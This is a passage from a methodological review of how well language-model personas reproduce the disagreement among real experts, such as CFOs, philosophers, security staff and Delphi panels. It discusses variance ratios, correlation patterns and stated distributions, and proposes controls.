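The ratio of 0.90 is the highest in any of these expert studies, probably mostly because the prompt includes the CFOs' own earlier answers. Squaring the ratios shows that the simulated panel has roughly 81% of the human variance with those answers and 7% without them. If a profile and a web search can supply only that 7%, then about nine tenths of the simulated variance among respondents with a history comes from that history. This is only an estimate, because first-time and returning respondents are different people.

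Even without a language model, copying each returning CFO's previous answer would give a disagreement ratio of about 1, because the spread of human answers changes little from quarter to quarter. So the model's ratio of 0.90 is not evidence that it can work out how a CFO would see the economy.

There is better evidence in how well it predicted individual answers. Graham and colleagues took 3,594 responses and repeated the predictions with parts of the prompt removed:

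| In the prompt | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile, web search or both | about 10% |
| Earlier answers only | 31% |
| Earlier answers and company profile | 36% |
| All three | 38% |

They did not report disagreement ratios for these six versions, which would have shown how much spread the history adds for the same people.

They did check whether the model merely repeated the last answer. Among CFOs who had also responded in the previous quarter, the model's score still helped to predict the new answer after they accounted for the previous one. The relationship was weaker but remained when they also removed each company's average and the changes shared by all companies. The model was therefore doing more than copying one number, but some of its advantage may come from averaging several earlier answers, which a simple formula could also do.

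Replacing GPT-5.4 with Gemma 4, an open-weight model with no web search, gave almost the same results, which also suggests that the data in the prompt mattered more than the model. Predictions of a company's revenue growth were weaker than those of optimism, with an *R*² of 0.07 in the simplest analysis. Optimism scores depend partly on how a person tends to use a 0 to 100 scale, which a few earlier answers reveal. A forecast of next year's sales depends more on orders and plans that outsiders can't see.

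An organisation that already surveys experts could use this method to estimate their answers between rounds, or to fill in for those who miss one. Graham and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable for companies that have never taken part, and that it would probably get worse if CFOs stopped answering. Simulating experts where no panel exists is like simulating the first-time respondents, for whom the ratio was 0.26.

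### Which details widen opinion

A more detailed biography might substitute for earlier answers when those aren't available. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested this with seven models and 100 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots about subjects such as religion, gender and AI ethics. The personas were 20 fictional people, each described at four levels of detail, from one sentence giving an occupation to a 150-word life story. As a control, each model also answered every question 20 times with no persona.

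Yao extracted the separate opinions from each answer, converted them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the average distance between them. The occupation alone increased this distance in all seven models, and in most models it accounted for most of the total gain. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently increase the distance, and in three models reduced it. Education, income and politics added almost nothing, and the life story brought the distance back up slightly. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 or asking for diverse perspectives made almost no difference.

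Adding personas helped more than lengthening their descriptions. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups of five, 59 to 82% of the types of opinion in one group had no close match in another. Some of this is chance, since about 30% were unmatched when Yao split a set of answers generated without personas in half. Personas helped less when they talked to one another, increasing the number of distinct types of opinion by 15% in a group discussion, compared with 46% when each answered alone.

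These results measure how many different opinions appear, and Yao had no human answers to compare them with. An implausible opinion can increase the distance as much as a thoughtful one. The questions asked for views rather than estimates, so an elementary school teacher and a nurse had many different things to say. When asked for estimates, personas with different specialisms can still give the same number, as the European forecasters did.

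Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, looked for details that make people within one group differ. In three US political surveys, the answers of personas with demographic details, party and ideology depended too much on party. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation as it did among people, and the standard deviation within parties was 41 to 91% of the human figure. Bang and colleagues cite a related problem with simulated philosophers, whose answers to different questions are too strongly correlated.

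Backstories, higher temperatures and instructions to be diverse made the answers less uniform, but mainly by adding noise. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the consistency of each persona's answers fell to 33 to 59% of the human level. These personas moved to the other side of the scale in 15 to 18% of cases, compared with 8.1% for people who answered the same questions ten days apart.

Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona three lasting traits, drawn at random: how closely the person follows politics, how important each of six values is to them, and whether their views on each issue are more liberal or more conservative than those of people who share their general politics. Personas who follow politics less got more of these departures. The researchers then sharpened the answer probabilities, as a low temperature does, and adjusted them to match published totals for each party.

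On Qwen, these personas were 95% as consistent as people, and the relations between their answers matched the human ones more closely than those of any other persona type with similar consistency. The views on individual issues mattered most. Removing them worsened the match on both open-weight models, while removing the values worsened it on one and improved it on the other. Irrelevant details such as hobbies and routines gave a clearly worse match than the full set of traits, so the improvement did not come from longer prompts.

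In another check of where the variety came from, the researchers left the new traits out of the prompt and used the same random draws to shift the answer probabilities directly. On Qwen, this produced most of the improvement, so the model's interpretation of the traits contributed little. But it produced almost none on Gemma 4, where the traits helped only when the model interpreted their description.

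The same approach could widen the range of views on a panel of simulated experts. For example, a persona could describe a malware analyst who has more confidence in current defences than most malware analysts do. But the researcher would decide how many analysts dissent and by how much, and could reach any disagreement ratio by adjusting those numbers. A fair test would choose the numbers using one group of questions and experts, then leave them unchanged for another. Bang and colleagues did this when they chose their settings on one survey and kept them for the other two.

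### What to put in a persona, and what to compare it with

The most useful thing to include in a persona is evidence of how a particular expert thinks. The best evidence is the expert's earlier answers to the same question, followed by their published positions, forecasts or arguments on related questions, all with dates. If no such record exists, the persona should describe the expert's specialism in a sentence and include what could lead them to a different answer from a colleague, such as the method they use, the data they have seen or the assumption they doubt. The researcher should take these details from real experts where possible and record the source of each.

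A persona doesn't need an age, gender or hometown unless there is evidence that they affect answers in the field. It also shouldn't include a sentence that nearly restates the question, unless that sentence reports what a real expert has said. Neutral personas are a bad choice for studying disagreement. Because experts rarely work from the same documents, it is also worth giving personas different briefings, then running a second version in which they all get the same one. The difference in spread between the two versions is the part that comes from differences in information.

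The essential control is to ask the same question without a persona, using the same briefing, model and settings, as many times as the whole panel answers it. A panel of ten personas with ten repeats each needs 100 control runs. The study should report the standard deviation of the control runs as well as their accuracy.

Suppose the European study's no-persona runs for current-year inflation had a standard deviation of 0.028, an invented figure, and that runs with a persona were equally noisy. The variance due to stable differences between the personas would then be 0.030² − 0.028² = 0.000116. Its square root is 0.011, so counting only these differences would lower the disagreement ratio from 0.18 to 0.07.

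Other controls separate the sources of whatever spread remains:

| Control | Spread that it measures |
|---|---|
| No persona | Noise from repeated runs |
| Irrelevant details of the same length, with repeats | Stable differences caused by any change in the text |
| Persona without the expert's earlier answers | What the description adds |
| Earlier answers copied without a model | What the human data supply |

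The irrelevant details are necessary because Murthy and colleagues found that even unrelated text can make simulated people more distinct. If a panel of malware analysts with different hobbies disagrees as much as a panel with different specialisms, the specialisms add nothing to the spread. The last two rows apply only when the prompt contains an expert's earlier answers, and both should use the same experts as the full version.

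## Checking whether simulated experts disagree as real ones do

A simulated panel can pass every control for noise, have a disagreement ratio of 1 and still be a poor substitute for real experts. Its members may disagree about questions that real experts consider settled, or combine positions that hardly any real expert combines. A researcher therefore needs to check whether the same questions divide the simulated and real panels, whether the same positions go together in both, and whether the same kinds of expert hold them.

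### Measuring the pattern of disagreement

In an invented example, two malware analysts and two compliance officers judge three claims, A, B and C. Four personas with the same jobs then judge them too. Everyone accepts C, and the other answers are:

| | Experts on A | Experts on B | Personas on A | Personas on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware analyst 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Malware analyst 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
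| Compliance officer 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| Compliance officer 2 | no | no | no | no |

Both panels split evenly on A and on B, so the disagreement ratio is 1 for each claim. But the experts who accept A also accept B (a correlation of 1), while a persona's answer on A doesn't predict its answer on B (a correlation of 0). Job predicts the experts' answers on both claims, but the personas' answers only on A. If the personas had all accepted B and split evenly on C instead, the average variance across the three claims would still have matched the experts', even though every expert accepts C.

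A survey of 100 questions has 4,950 pairs of questions, so researchers need a summary. One option is to correlate the experts' 4,950 correlations with the model's. A result near 1 means that positions that go together among experts also go together among personas.

Principal component analysis shows how many separate lines of disagreement a panel has. A component is a weighted combination of questions. The first component accounts for as much of the variation in the answers as any single combination can, and each later one accounts for as much of the rest as possible. For two questions with a correlation *r* of zero or more, the first component accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation, which is 100% for the experts in the example and 50% for the personas.

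Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two sets of shares, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

divergence = ½ × sum of *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ × sum of *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no answer in common. If experts split 50/50 and personas split 90/10, *M* is 70/30 and the divergence is 0.15. The measure ignores the order of the options, so on a five-point scale it treats a shift from 1 to 2 the same as a shift from 1 to 5. If a researcher applies it one question at a time, it also can't detect what is wrong with the personas in the table, because their shares match the experts' on every claim.

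### Simulated philosophers

Philosophers are a good test case because they disagree about many questions and many of them have published their positions. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the online profiles of 277 professional philosophers, who gave 5,281 answers to 100 questions from the PhilPapers survey. They turned each profile into a persona listing the philosopher's institution, doctorate, up to five specialisms and up to eight other interests. Six language models, and a further-trained version of one of them, answered the questions as each philosopher at a temperature of 0. The answers range from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), with "agnostic" in the middle.

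The philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models'. The square root of the ratio between the average variances gives an approximate disagreement ratio:

| | Average variance per question | Disagreement ratio | Strongest correlation between background and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 0.062 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
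| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 0.028 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

These ratios are far above the 0.16 for the simulated European forecasters, and Claude's might count as a fair match. The pattern of disagreement matched much less well. Shi and Haupt correlated the list of human correlations with each model's list and got results from 0.04 to 0.16. Six components accounted for 22% of the variation among the philosophers and 28 to 34% among the personas, so the personas disagreed along fewer dimensions. The philosophers' first component combined questions about logic, metaphysics and the mind, while GPT-4o's consisted mostly of questions about consciousness and the mind. Shi and Haupt suspect that the models group questions by topic, whereas a philosopher's commitments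 often connect distant topics. For example, physicalism about the mind correlated with atheism at about 0.52 among the philosophers.

The simulated philosophers' views also depended too heavily on their specialisms. In the full PhilPapers survey of 2020, which had 1,785 respondents, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason. Among the simulated philosophers, the gap averaged 69 points. The full survey showed no significant link between specialising in philosophy of biology and accepting the biological view of personal identity (roughly, that a person is a living organism), but four models produced an average gap of 43 points. The specialism and the view may share only the word "biology".

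Shi and Haupt count it as a success that GPT-5.1 reproduced the strong link between specialising in philosophy of religion and accepting theism. In the full survey, 78% of these specialists accepted theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. In GPT-5.1's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.88. But if each philosopher either accepts theism or does not, a gap between 17% and 78% can't produce a correlation above about 0.61, however many of them specialise in religion. GPT-5.1 therefore probably exaggerated this link as well.

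The personas did not predict individual philosophers' answers well either. On arguments for theism, the question that divided the philosophers most, the models' typical error was 0.45. Guessing the average answer for every philosopher would have given a smaller error of about 0.41, the standard deviation of their answers.

### How far to trust the philosophers study

The main weakness is that 81% of the possible human answers are missing, leaving about 53 per question. In a typical pair of questions, only about 10 philosophers answered both if they skipped questions independently, or 53 if the same people answered everything. A correlation near zero therefore has a standard error between 0.14 and 0.33, which limits how well any simulation could match the human correlations. If the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented figure), even a perfect simulation would score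 only 0.41 to 0.73. The models' scores of 0.04 to 0.16 are still low, but the shortfall is smaller than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

Missing answers also affect the count of significant links. About 5% of the links between background and position were statistically significant among the philosophers, which is what chance alone would produce, compared with 13 to 18% among the personas. But a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be significant with 53 answers, and only about 0.17 with GPT-5.1's 136 answers per question. The sizes of the strongest links are better evidence. In the full survey, where chance matters less, the strongest was 0.29, about a third of GPT-5.1's 0.93. Some of the individual examples rest on fewer than five specialists in the sample of 277, as Shi and Haupt acknowledge, so the comparison with the full survey matters most for those examples.

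The models' answers had gaps too, with 30 to 64% missing. Shi and Haupt attribute these to refusals and unreadable replies, yet every reply from the commercial models was readable. Some gaps may have arisen because the analysis kept only one option per question, while a persona could reply by naming just one option, such as "accept physicalism". If that was not the option the analysis kept, the persona would have no recorded answer. If personas mostly mention an option to accept it, the recorded answers would vary less than the personas' full views. A fairer test would make each persona rate every option, and would count only the questions that the matching philosopher had answered.

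The study also ran the models at a temperature of 0, so it measures only the spread of their most likely answers. Some of the missing variance might return at a temperature of 1, but Shi and Haupt leave that test to future work. Each persona answered only once, so we don't know how much of the spread would remain with a different wording. The human variance includes some retest noise. If a fifth of it were noise, the stable human variance would be 1.2 to 1.9 times the models' total.

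None of these problems would easily explain why the gap is 69 points in the models' answers but 26 in the profession. The evidence that models exaggerate differences between specialisms is therefore stronger than the evidence about exactly how much variance they lose.

### Training a model on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt also tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 3,434 pairs of answers based on a 2009 survey. Each pair contained a philosopher's real position, treated as the better answer, and its opposite, so "accept" was paired with "reject".

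The simulated correlations between questions became closer in size to the human ones, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which fell from 0.200 to 0.146. That comparison ignores which questions each correlation belongs to, however, and the match between correlations for the same questions rose only from 0.06 to 0.08. The variance fell by a third, and the number of questions on which every persona gave the same answer rose from 7 to 15. But answers about functionalism, a theory of consciousness, became much more varied, while those about the identity theory, one of its rivals, became unanimous.

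Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have learned a "correct" position for each question. This is likely because the training data contained no details of the philosophers' backgrounds, so the model could get most pairs right by always preferring the majority's position. The training also made the model more likely to reply that it favoured a combination of views. These replies were discarded as invalid, but a few may have been reasonable, since some philosophers hold combined views.

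### Simulated security teams

A security operations centre is the team that monitors an organisation's networks for attacks. Its staff are hard to recruit for surveys because they are busy and often bound by confidentiality. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked six of these professionals about the use of AI in their centres. Six models, at their default temperatures, then simulated the six people ten times each.

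Repeated runs of the same model agreed only in part, even for the most consistent models. Different models seldom agreed with one another, and they matched the human answers just as poorly. The six professionals also differed widely. Their disagreement is the right benchmark for the personas, since a persona shouldn't be expected to match its expert perfectly. If a persona's answers are no closer to its own expert's than the other five experts' answers are, the description hasn't helped the model simulate that person.

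The prompt may have caused some of the inconsistency. The model had to imagine a population of experts with diverse viewpoints and write all their answers in one reply. It could make expert 4 disagree because experts 1 to 3 had agreed, then give the dissenting view to a different expert on the next run. Asking each persona in a separate conversation would avoid this.

Giarimpampa and colleagues also simulated whole populations. They used an earlier study of how 20 practitioners handle security alarms, and had each model produce a synthetic group of the same size. Each model gave nearly the same distribution of answers on all ten runs. This result is consistent with the unstable personas, and is no evidence that any individual persona has a stable position. If 20 personas each choose between two options by coin toss, about half of them will change their answer on the next run, but the group's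 share for either option will usually stay within about 11 points of 50%.

The stable distributions still differed from the practitioners'. The models looked close to the practitioners by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most were far away by chi-square divergence. The latter squares the difference between the model's share and the human share for each option, divides it by the human share and adds up the results, so it heavily penalises errors on rare answers. Suppose 16 of 20 practitioners choose option A, three choose B and one chooses C, while a model's shares are 60%, 15% and 25%. On scales where 1 is a perfect match, the model scores 0.94 by Jensen-Shannon divergence and 0.54 by chi-square. The chi-square score would rise to 0.80 if just one practitioner moved from A to C, and if nobody had chosen C, the formula would divide by zero.

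With only 20 practitioners, the chi-square result depends heavily on one or two people. The models answered consistently, so randomness in their sampling did not cause the gap, but chance in who took part in the original study could have.

Giarimpampa and colleagues compared seven models with eight surveys of security practitioners from 2017 to 2025, published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Each model's runs again agreed with one another, but its answers were far from the practitioners' in every year and did not change as theirs did. The match was no better for surveys published before a model's training data ended.

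Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that models give less varied, more moderate answers than experts do. For individual personas, they base this mainly on their reading of the responses, in which different personas often repeated the same generic best practice.

### What six experts can support

Answers from six experts are enough to show that a model failed to reproduce what those six people said. They can also reveal views that the model never produces, and one such view may be more useful to a researcher than a table of similarity scores.

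Six experts can't establish how much the profession disagrees, because the interval around their standard deviation is so wide. They also can't show that a view is absent from the profession. If 20% of practitioners hold a view, there is a 26% chance that none of the six does, so a persona that correctly expresses it could look wrong. Correlations between questions are nearly impossible to establish, because with six people a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. With only two managers, two analysts and two specialists, the panel is also too small to separate the effect of a role from the effect of the two individuals who held it.

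### Simulated Delphi panels

Surveys record people's opinions, whereas a Delphi study usually aims to produce a usable estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, needed thousands of estimates of how AI would change the number, success and cost of cyberattacks. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions once as each of five personas.

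The personas' probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker gets past a given defence, were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, because total risk is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. Underestimating three of these factors by half, for example, gives an eighth of the correct total. In the scenario studied, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the personas'.

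The personas also disagreed less with one another, relative to their average, than the experts did. Murray and colleagues say this could be genuine agreement or a sign that the personas were too similar. If the comparison used the experts' final estimates, as the risk model did, discussion should have made this gap smaller, because it usually brings experts closer together and the personas had none. The experts' combined estimates also had heavier tails at higher levels of AI capability, with more weight on extreme outcomes as the questions moved further from anything yet observed. The personas' estimates did not show this pattern.

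Lorenz and Fritz repeated this ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which let them compare the effect of the persona with that of the base model (here, the underlying commercial model, not one trained only to predict text):

| | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

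Changing the model therefore had twice the effect of changing the persona at first, and about nine times the effect after feedback. Even the 2.4 points include random variation between repeated answers from the same persona, which can't be separated out because each persona answered only once per round.

Another test replaced the five simulated specialists with five identical "superforecasters", people with a strong record of making accurate predictions. On questions about AI-assisted malware, this moved the panel's average estimates by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. Two human panels had differed by 16.6 points on the same questions. So the specialist descriptions had little effect on the average, but this test doesn't show how they affected the spread.

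### Why to compare first rounds

Because of the feedback between rounds, the final spread in a Delphi study is partly a product of the method. Suppose each expert moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the group's mean:

new answer = (1 − *w*) × old answer + *w* × mean

If each respondent moves a fraction *w* of the way toward the group mean, the mean stays the same and the standard deviation shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its old value. If everyone moves halfway in each of two rounds of feedback, only a quarter of the original spread remains. Comparing final rounds therefore mixes how far apart the respondents were at the start with how readily they move toward the group.

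In the ransomware study, simulated and human experts gave way at different rates. Lorenz and Fritz report a measure of how far apart each panel's estimates were, where lower values mean closer agreement:

| | First round | After feedback | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.73 | 0.55 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 80% |

Opus's answers had 67% of the human spread in the first round but only 35% after feedback. GPT-5.1's personas disagreed little from the start, with about 14% of the human spread both before and after feedback. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using first-round spread rather than final spread as a signal of uncertainty.

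Feedback can also remove a correct minority view. One question in the ransomware study asked for the average ransom. The briefing listed a typical payment of $550,000 and stated that 30% of victims pay. The human experts took the question to mean the average among victims who pay, and their first estimates were near $550,000. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and first estimated about $165,000.

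On Opus, only one persona read the question as the experts did. It began at $575,000, saw that it was an outlier and lowered its answer to $275,000. Its counterpart on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and explained that the others seemed to be mixing up two quantities. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000. Most of the first-round spread had come from the ambiguous wording, and on Opus the feedback hid the ambiguity. The best way to catch this kind of ambiguity is to read the first-round rationales before anyone sees the group's answers.

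The pipeline in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in making simulated experts converge. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and the pipeline estimates the probability that various objections to it hold. GPT-4o-mini answers as 50 experts in 40 roles, at a temperature of 1.5. After each round, every expert sees the others' answers. The process stops once the standard deviation of the answers falls below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final estimate gives more weight to experts whose answers changed less between rounds.

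Because the procedure stops once the spread falls below 10 points, a final spread below 10 can't be evidence that experts would agree. The weighting penalises a simulated expert who changes position in response to a good argument. The initial spread is also hard to interpret, because a temperature of 1.5 adds noise, which Barrett and colleagues did not separate from differences between roles.

Their published estimate is a 71% chance, plus or minus 6 points, that cyber risks will outpace monitoring. The 6 points are the standard deviation across ten runs of the whole pipeline, so they show how repeatable the pipeline is. Readers could also mistake them for a measure of how far its 50 experts disagreed.

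On 100 questions from Metaculus, the simulated experts' forecasts tended to vary more when their combined forecast was wrong (*p* = 0.053, just short of the usual threshold for significance). This is some evidence that the spread can serve as a rough warning of error. The test did not examine how much human specialists disagree, so it doesn't show that the spread measures their disagreement.

### Agreement on central estimates

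A simulated panel with the wrong spread can still have a useful average. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) compared Gemini with six earlier expert consensus studies and found that it leaned the same way as the experts on 84% of 32 items. Gemini leaned the same way as a new panel of sleep specialists on 95% of items. This is a loose test, since a model passes whether 55% or 95% of the experts are on that side.

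A single model's scores can track the average of experts who barely agree with one another, without reproducing any of their disagreement. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.158, while a model's scores correlated at 0.715 with the experts' mean. These figures aren't directly comparable, because averaging cancels out much of the difference between individual experts. An expert who correlates at 0.158 with each colleague should correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other 15. The model still did much better than that, but both it and the experts gave nearly everything high scores, so the result depends on small differences.

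Simulated panels also respond to evidence. Lorenz and Fritz had panels predict how well AI agents would do on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The two commercial models' predictions correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates and were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks, the predictions became nearly useless or worse, so the panels had been using what they knew about the agents, not just extrapolating from the numbers. The personas' plausible ranges were less reliable, containing the true value only 39 to 80% of the time.

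Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 to repeat a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, then ran it again with observations from after 2018. The model's median estimates fell by 11 to 28%. Reconvening the original 22 experts to consider the same observations would have taken far longer. This speed helps someone who needs a first estimate for each of several hundred factors in a risk model. For that person, an accurate spread may matter less than knowing which estimates to send to human experts.

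The simulated and human averages agreed least where the experts had the least information. In the ransomware study, both simulated panels were close to the human medians for most probabilities. They differed more on the number of attackers, which had a baseline of 10. At the highest level of AI capability, the median estimate was 30 for the human experts, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1.

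## Asking the model for the distribution, and asking different models

The simulated panels of forecasters, philosophers and security staff were all attempts to recreate expert disagreement one answer at a time. A researcher can instead ask the model directly how real experts would divide. A researcher can also use a different model for each simulated expert, since switching models changed the estimates in Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study more than switching personas did.

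### How to ask for a stated distribution

For the off-switch statement in Field's survey, a prompt that asks for a stated distribution could read:

> Suppose a survey asks 100 researchers who published at a leading machine learning conference in the past two years how strongly they agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The options run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). What percentage would choose each option? Give five percentages that add up to 100. Do not give your own view or the answer of a typical researcher.

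The prompt should describe the people who take the real survey, including how the organisers recruited them. In Field's survey, safety researchers and academics answered very differently, so "AI experts" would be too vague. The question wording and answer options should also match the real survey's, including any "don't know" option.

Suppose the model replies with 20%, 30%, 20%, 20% and 10%. These shares have a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.27. The standard deviation in Field's survey was 1.32, so the disagreement ratio would be 0.96. If the model gives the same five percentages ten times, its repeat noise is zero, but it still predicts a standard deviation of 1.27 among the experts. If the percentages change from run to run, the researcher should average them and separately report how much they moved, as a measure of the forecast's instability. Reversing the options in half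 of the runs also helps, because their order affected Jev's probabilities in Priest's study.

The distribution a model states is a forecast of the answers a survey will record, including misreadings and answers that people would change the next day. The fair comparison is therefore with the panel's total variance, without subtracting retest noise. When the experts give numbers, the prompt can ask for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their best estimates. If the model gives its own 80% range for the quantity instead, that range describes the model's uncertainty, not how much the experts' estimates differ.

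### Why a model can describe a split that its answers don't show

Someone who always predicts heads for a coin biased towards heads may still know the exact odds. Most prompts for simulated respondents ask only for this kind of prediction. The single-answer prompt in *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), for example, asks for the reply of "a typical respondent" from a given country. A model with an accurate estimate that the country is split 60 to 40 should still choose the majority's option every time.

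Post-training narrows a model's own answers, but it probably distorts a stated distribution less. Survey reports and review articles describe disagreements, so a model can learn that a field is divided as it learns any other fact. Developers reward the kind of reply that reports such a division accurately. This would explain why, in the study by Wu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated distributions came so much closer to people's answers than its repeated answers did.

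### How close stated distributions come

The clearest comparison is in Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on subjects such as trust, the death penalty and confidence in banks. Two Claude models and two Llama models answered for about 100 real respondents per question, given each person's age, sex, race, education, region and politics. One prompt asked for the person's answer and the other for the probability that the person would choose each option. Chen and colleagues pooled the replies and measured their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution. They did the same with 16 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data:

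| | Single answers | Stated distributions |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.056 to 0.090 | 0.011 to 0.023 |
| World Values Survey | 0.23 to 0.38 | 0.037 to 0.046 |

If people split 50 to 50, a divergence of 0.011 corresponds to a forecast of about 62 to 38, and a divergence of 0.090 corresponds to a forecast of about 83 to 17. The 0.023 comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which gave unusable replies to 57% of the distribution prompts. The other three models scored 0.011 to 0.017. The second row leaves out the 8B model's stated distributions because 85% of its replies there were unusable.

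These prompts asked about one described person at a time, so the study did not test the simpler task of predicting how a whole group would divide. Although the totals were good, no model predicted individuals better than a table listing the most common answer among people with similar demographics, which was right 59% of the time. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. In the most extreme case, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Asking for probabilities did not fix this. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical excess on the General Social Survey was 8 percentage points with single answers and 10 with stated distributions. A forecast for a panel of security specialists could therefore get the overall shares right but place analysts and compliance officers much too far apart.

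Liu and colleagues build on an earlier benchmark by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025). The benchmark covers contentious questions from American polls, questions that divide countries, and how likely people were to read each of 235 books. Liu and colleagues report that Meister and colleagues found the distributions a model states when asked matched the shape of human opinion consistently better than the probabilities it gives to its own answers, which tend to concentrate on one or two options.

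Stated distributions have the opposite fault of being too even. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common), people's answers to the World Values Survey averaged 0.77. For the three models that Liu and colleagues tested, the stated distributions averaged 0.83 to 0.87, and the models' own answer probabilities averaged 0.17 to 0.51. A forecast that is always fairly even will look accurate wherever people are evenly divided. When OLMo 3.1, an open-weight model, stated distributions without being told which country to consider, they were closer to Mongolians' answers than to those of 64 of the other 65 countries and regions. OLMo had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly. Anyone comparing stated distributions with experts' answers should therefore include questions that the field regards as settled,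 and check whether the model is more accurate than a forecast that gives every option the same share.

The two kinds of distribution also had different most common answers on 37% of the questions, and neither was reliably closer to the answer that most people gave. Liu and colleagues then mixed the two in a way that would usually keep the model's own top answer. Across six models and the benchmark's three sets of questions, the mixture scored 0.73 on the same scale, against 0.75 for people, so its spread nearly matched that of people's answers. But correcting the spread made the forecast worse. Its distance from the human answers, on the measure that Ilia and Aziz used, rose from 0.29 to 0.34.

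### Predicting which questions divide people

A researcher with limited access to experts may care more about which questions will split them than about the exact shares. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?*, tested whether models could predict such splits among annotators, the people who label text for AI training. Several annotators had labeled each item, judging whether a post was hateful, whether it expressed a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, or which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. Models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters were given the annotators' instructions and predicted what share of annotators would say yes.

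Ni and colleagues compared stated shares with ten sampled answers in 120 settings. In 95% of the settings, the stated shares better predicted which items divided the annotators. The sampled answers were usually better at identifying the majority's label. But the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, so a model that followed it would tend to repeat the same answer. The two methods therefore differed partly in what they asked the model, as well as in how they measured disagreement.

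Even stated shares gave only a modest guide to disagreement. The variance they implied correlated with the annotators' actual variance at 0.18 to 0.46, depending on the task, for the best model on each. Ni and colleagues also selected items on which a third to a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. Averaged over the five tasks, the errors in the predicted share were:

| Method | Average error |
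|---|---|
| Training on human preferences, immediate answer | 26 points |
| Training on human preferences, reasons first | 21 points |
| Training to reason about problems with checkable answers | 25 points |
| Small models trained on annotators' labels | 16 to 18 points |
| Always predicting 50% | at most 17 points |

The last row follows from how the researchers chose the items, since the true share always lay between a third and two thirds. Always predicting 50% would do badly on ordinary items, where annotators mostly agree. Still, the row shows that the language models often predicted a clear majority when annotators were closely divided.

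Writing out reasons first helped models trained on human preferences. The third row covers DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which learned to reason at length through rewards for correct answers to problems such as mathematics. They beat their conventionally trained counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on the divided items, although results on ordinary items were mixed. Longer reasoning rarely helped. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with a single correct answer makes a model worse at representing several defensible answers, but they did not test this explanation. Since most leading models now reason before they answer, this 2025 result needs to be repeated on current models.

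The small models in the fourth row can't hold a conversation, but they beat the best language model on four of the five tasks. They had been trained on thousands of items, each labeled by several people, and few professions could supply that much data.

### Recall or prediction

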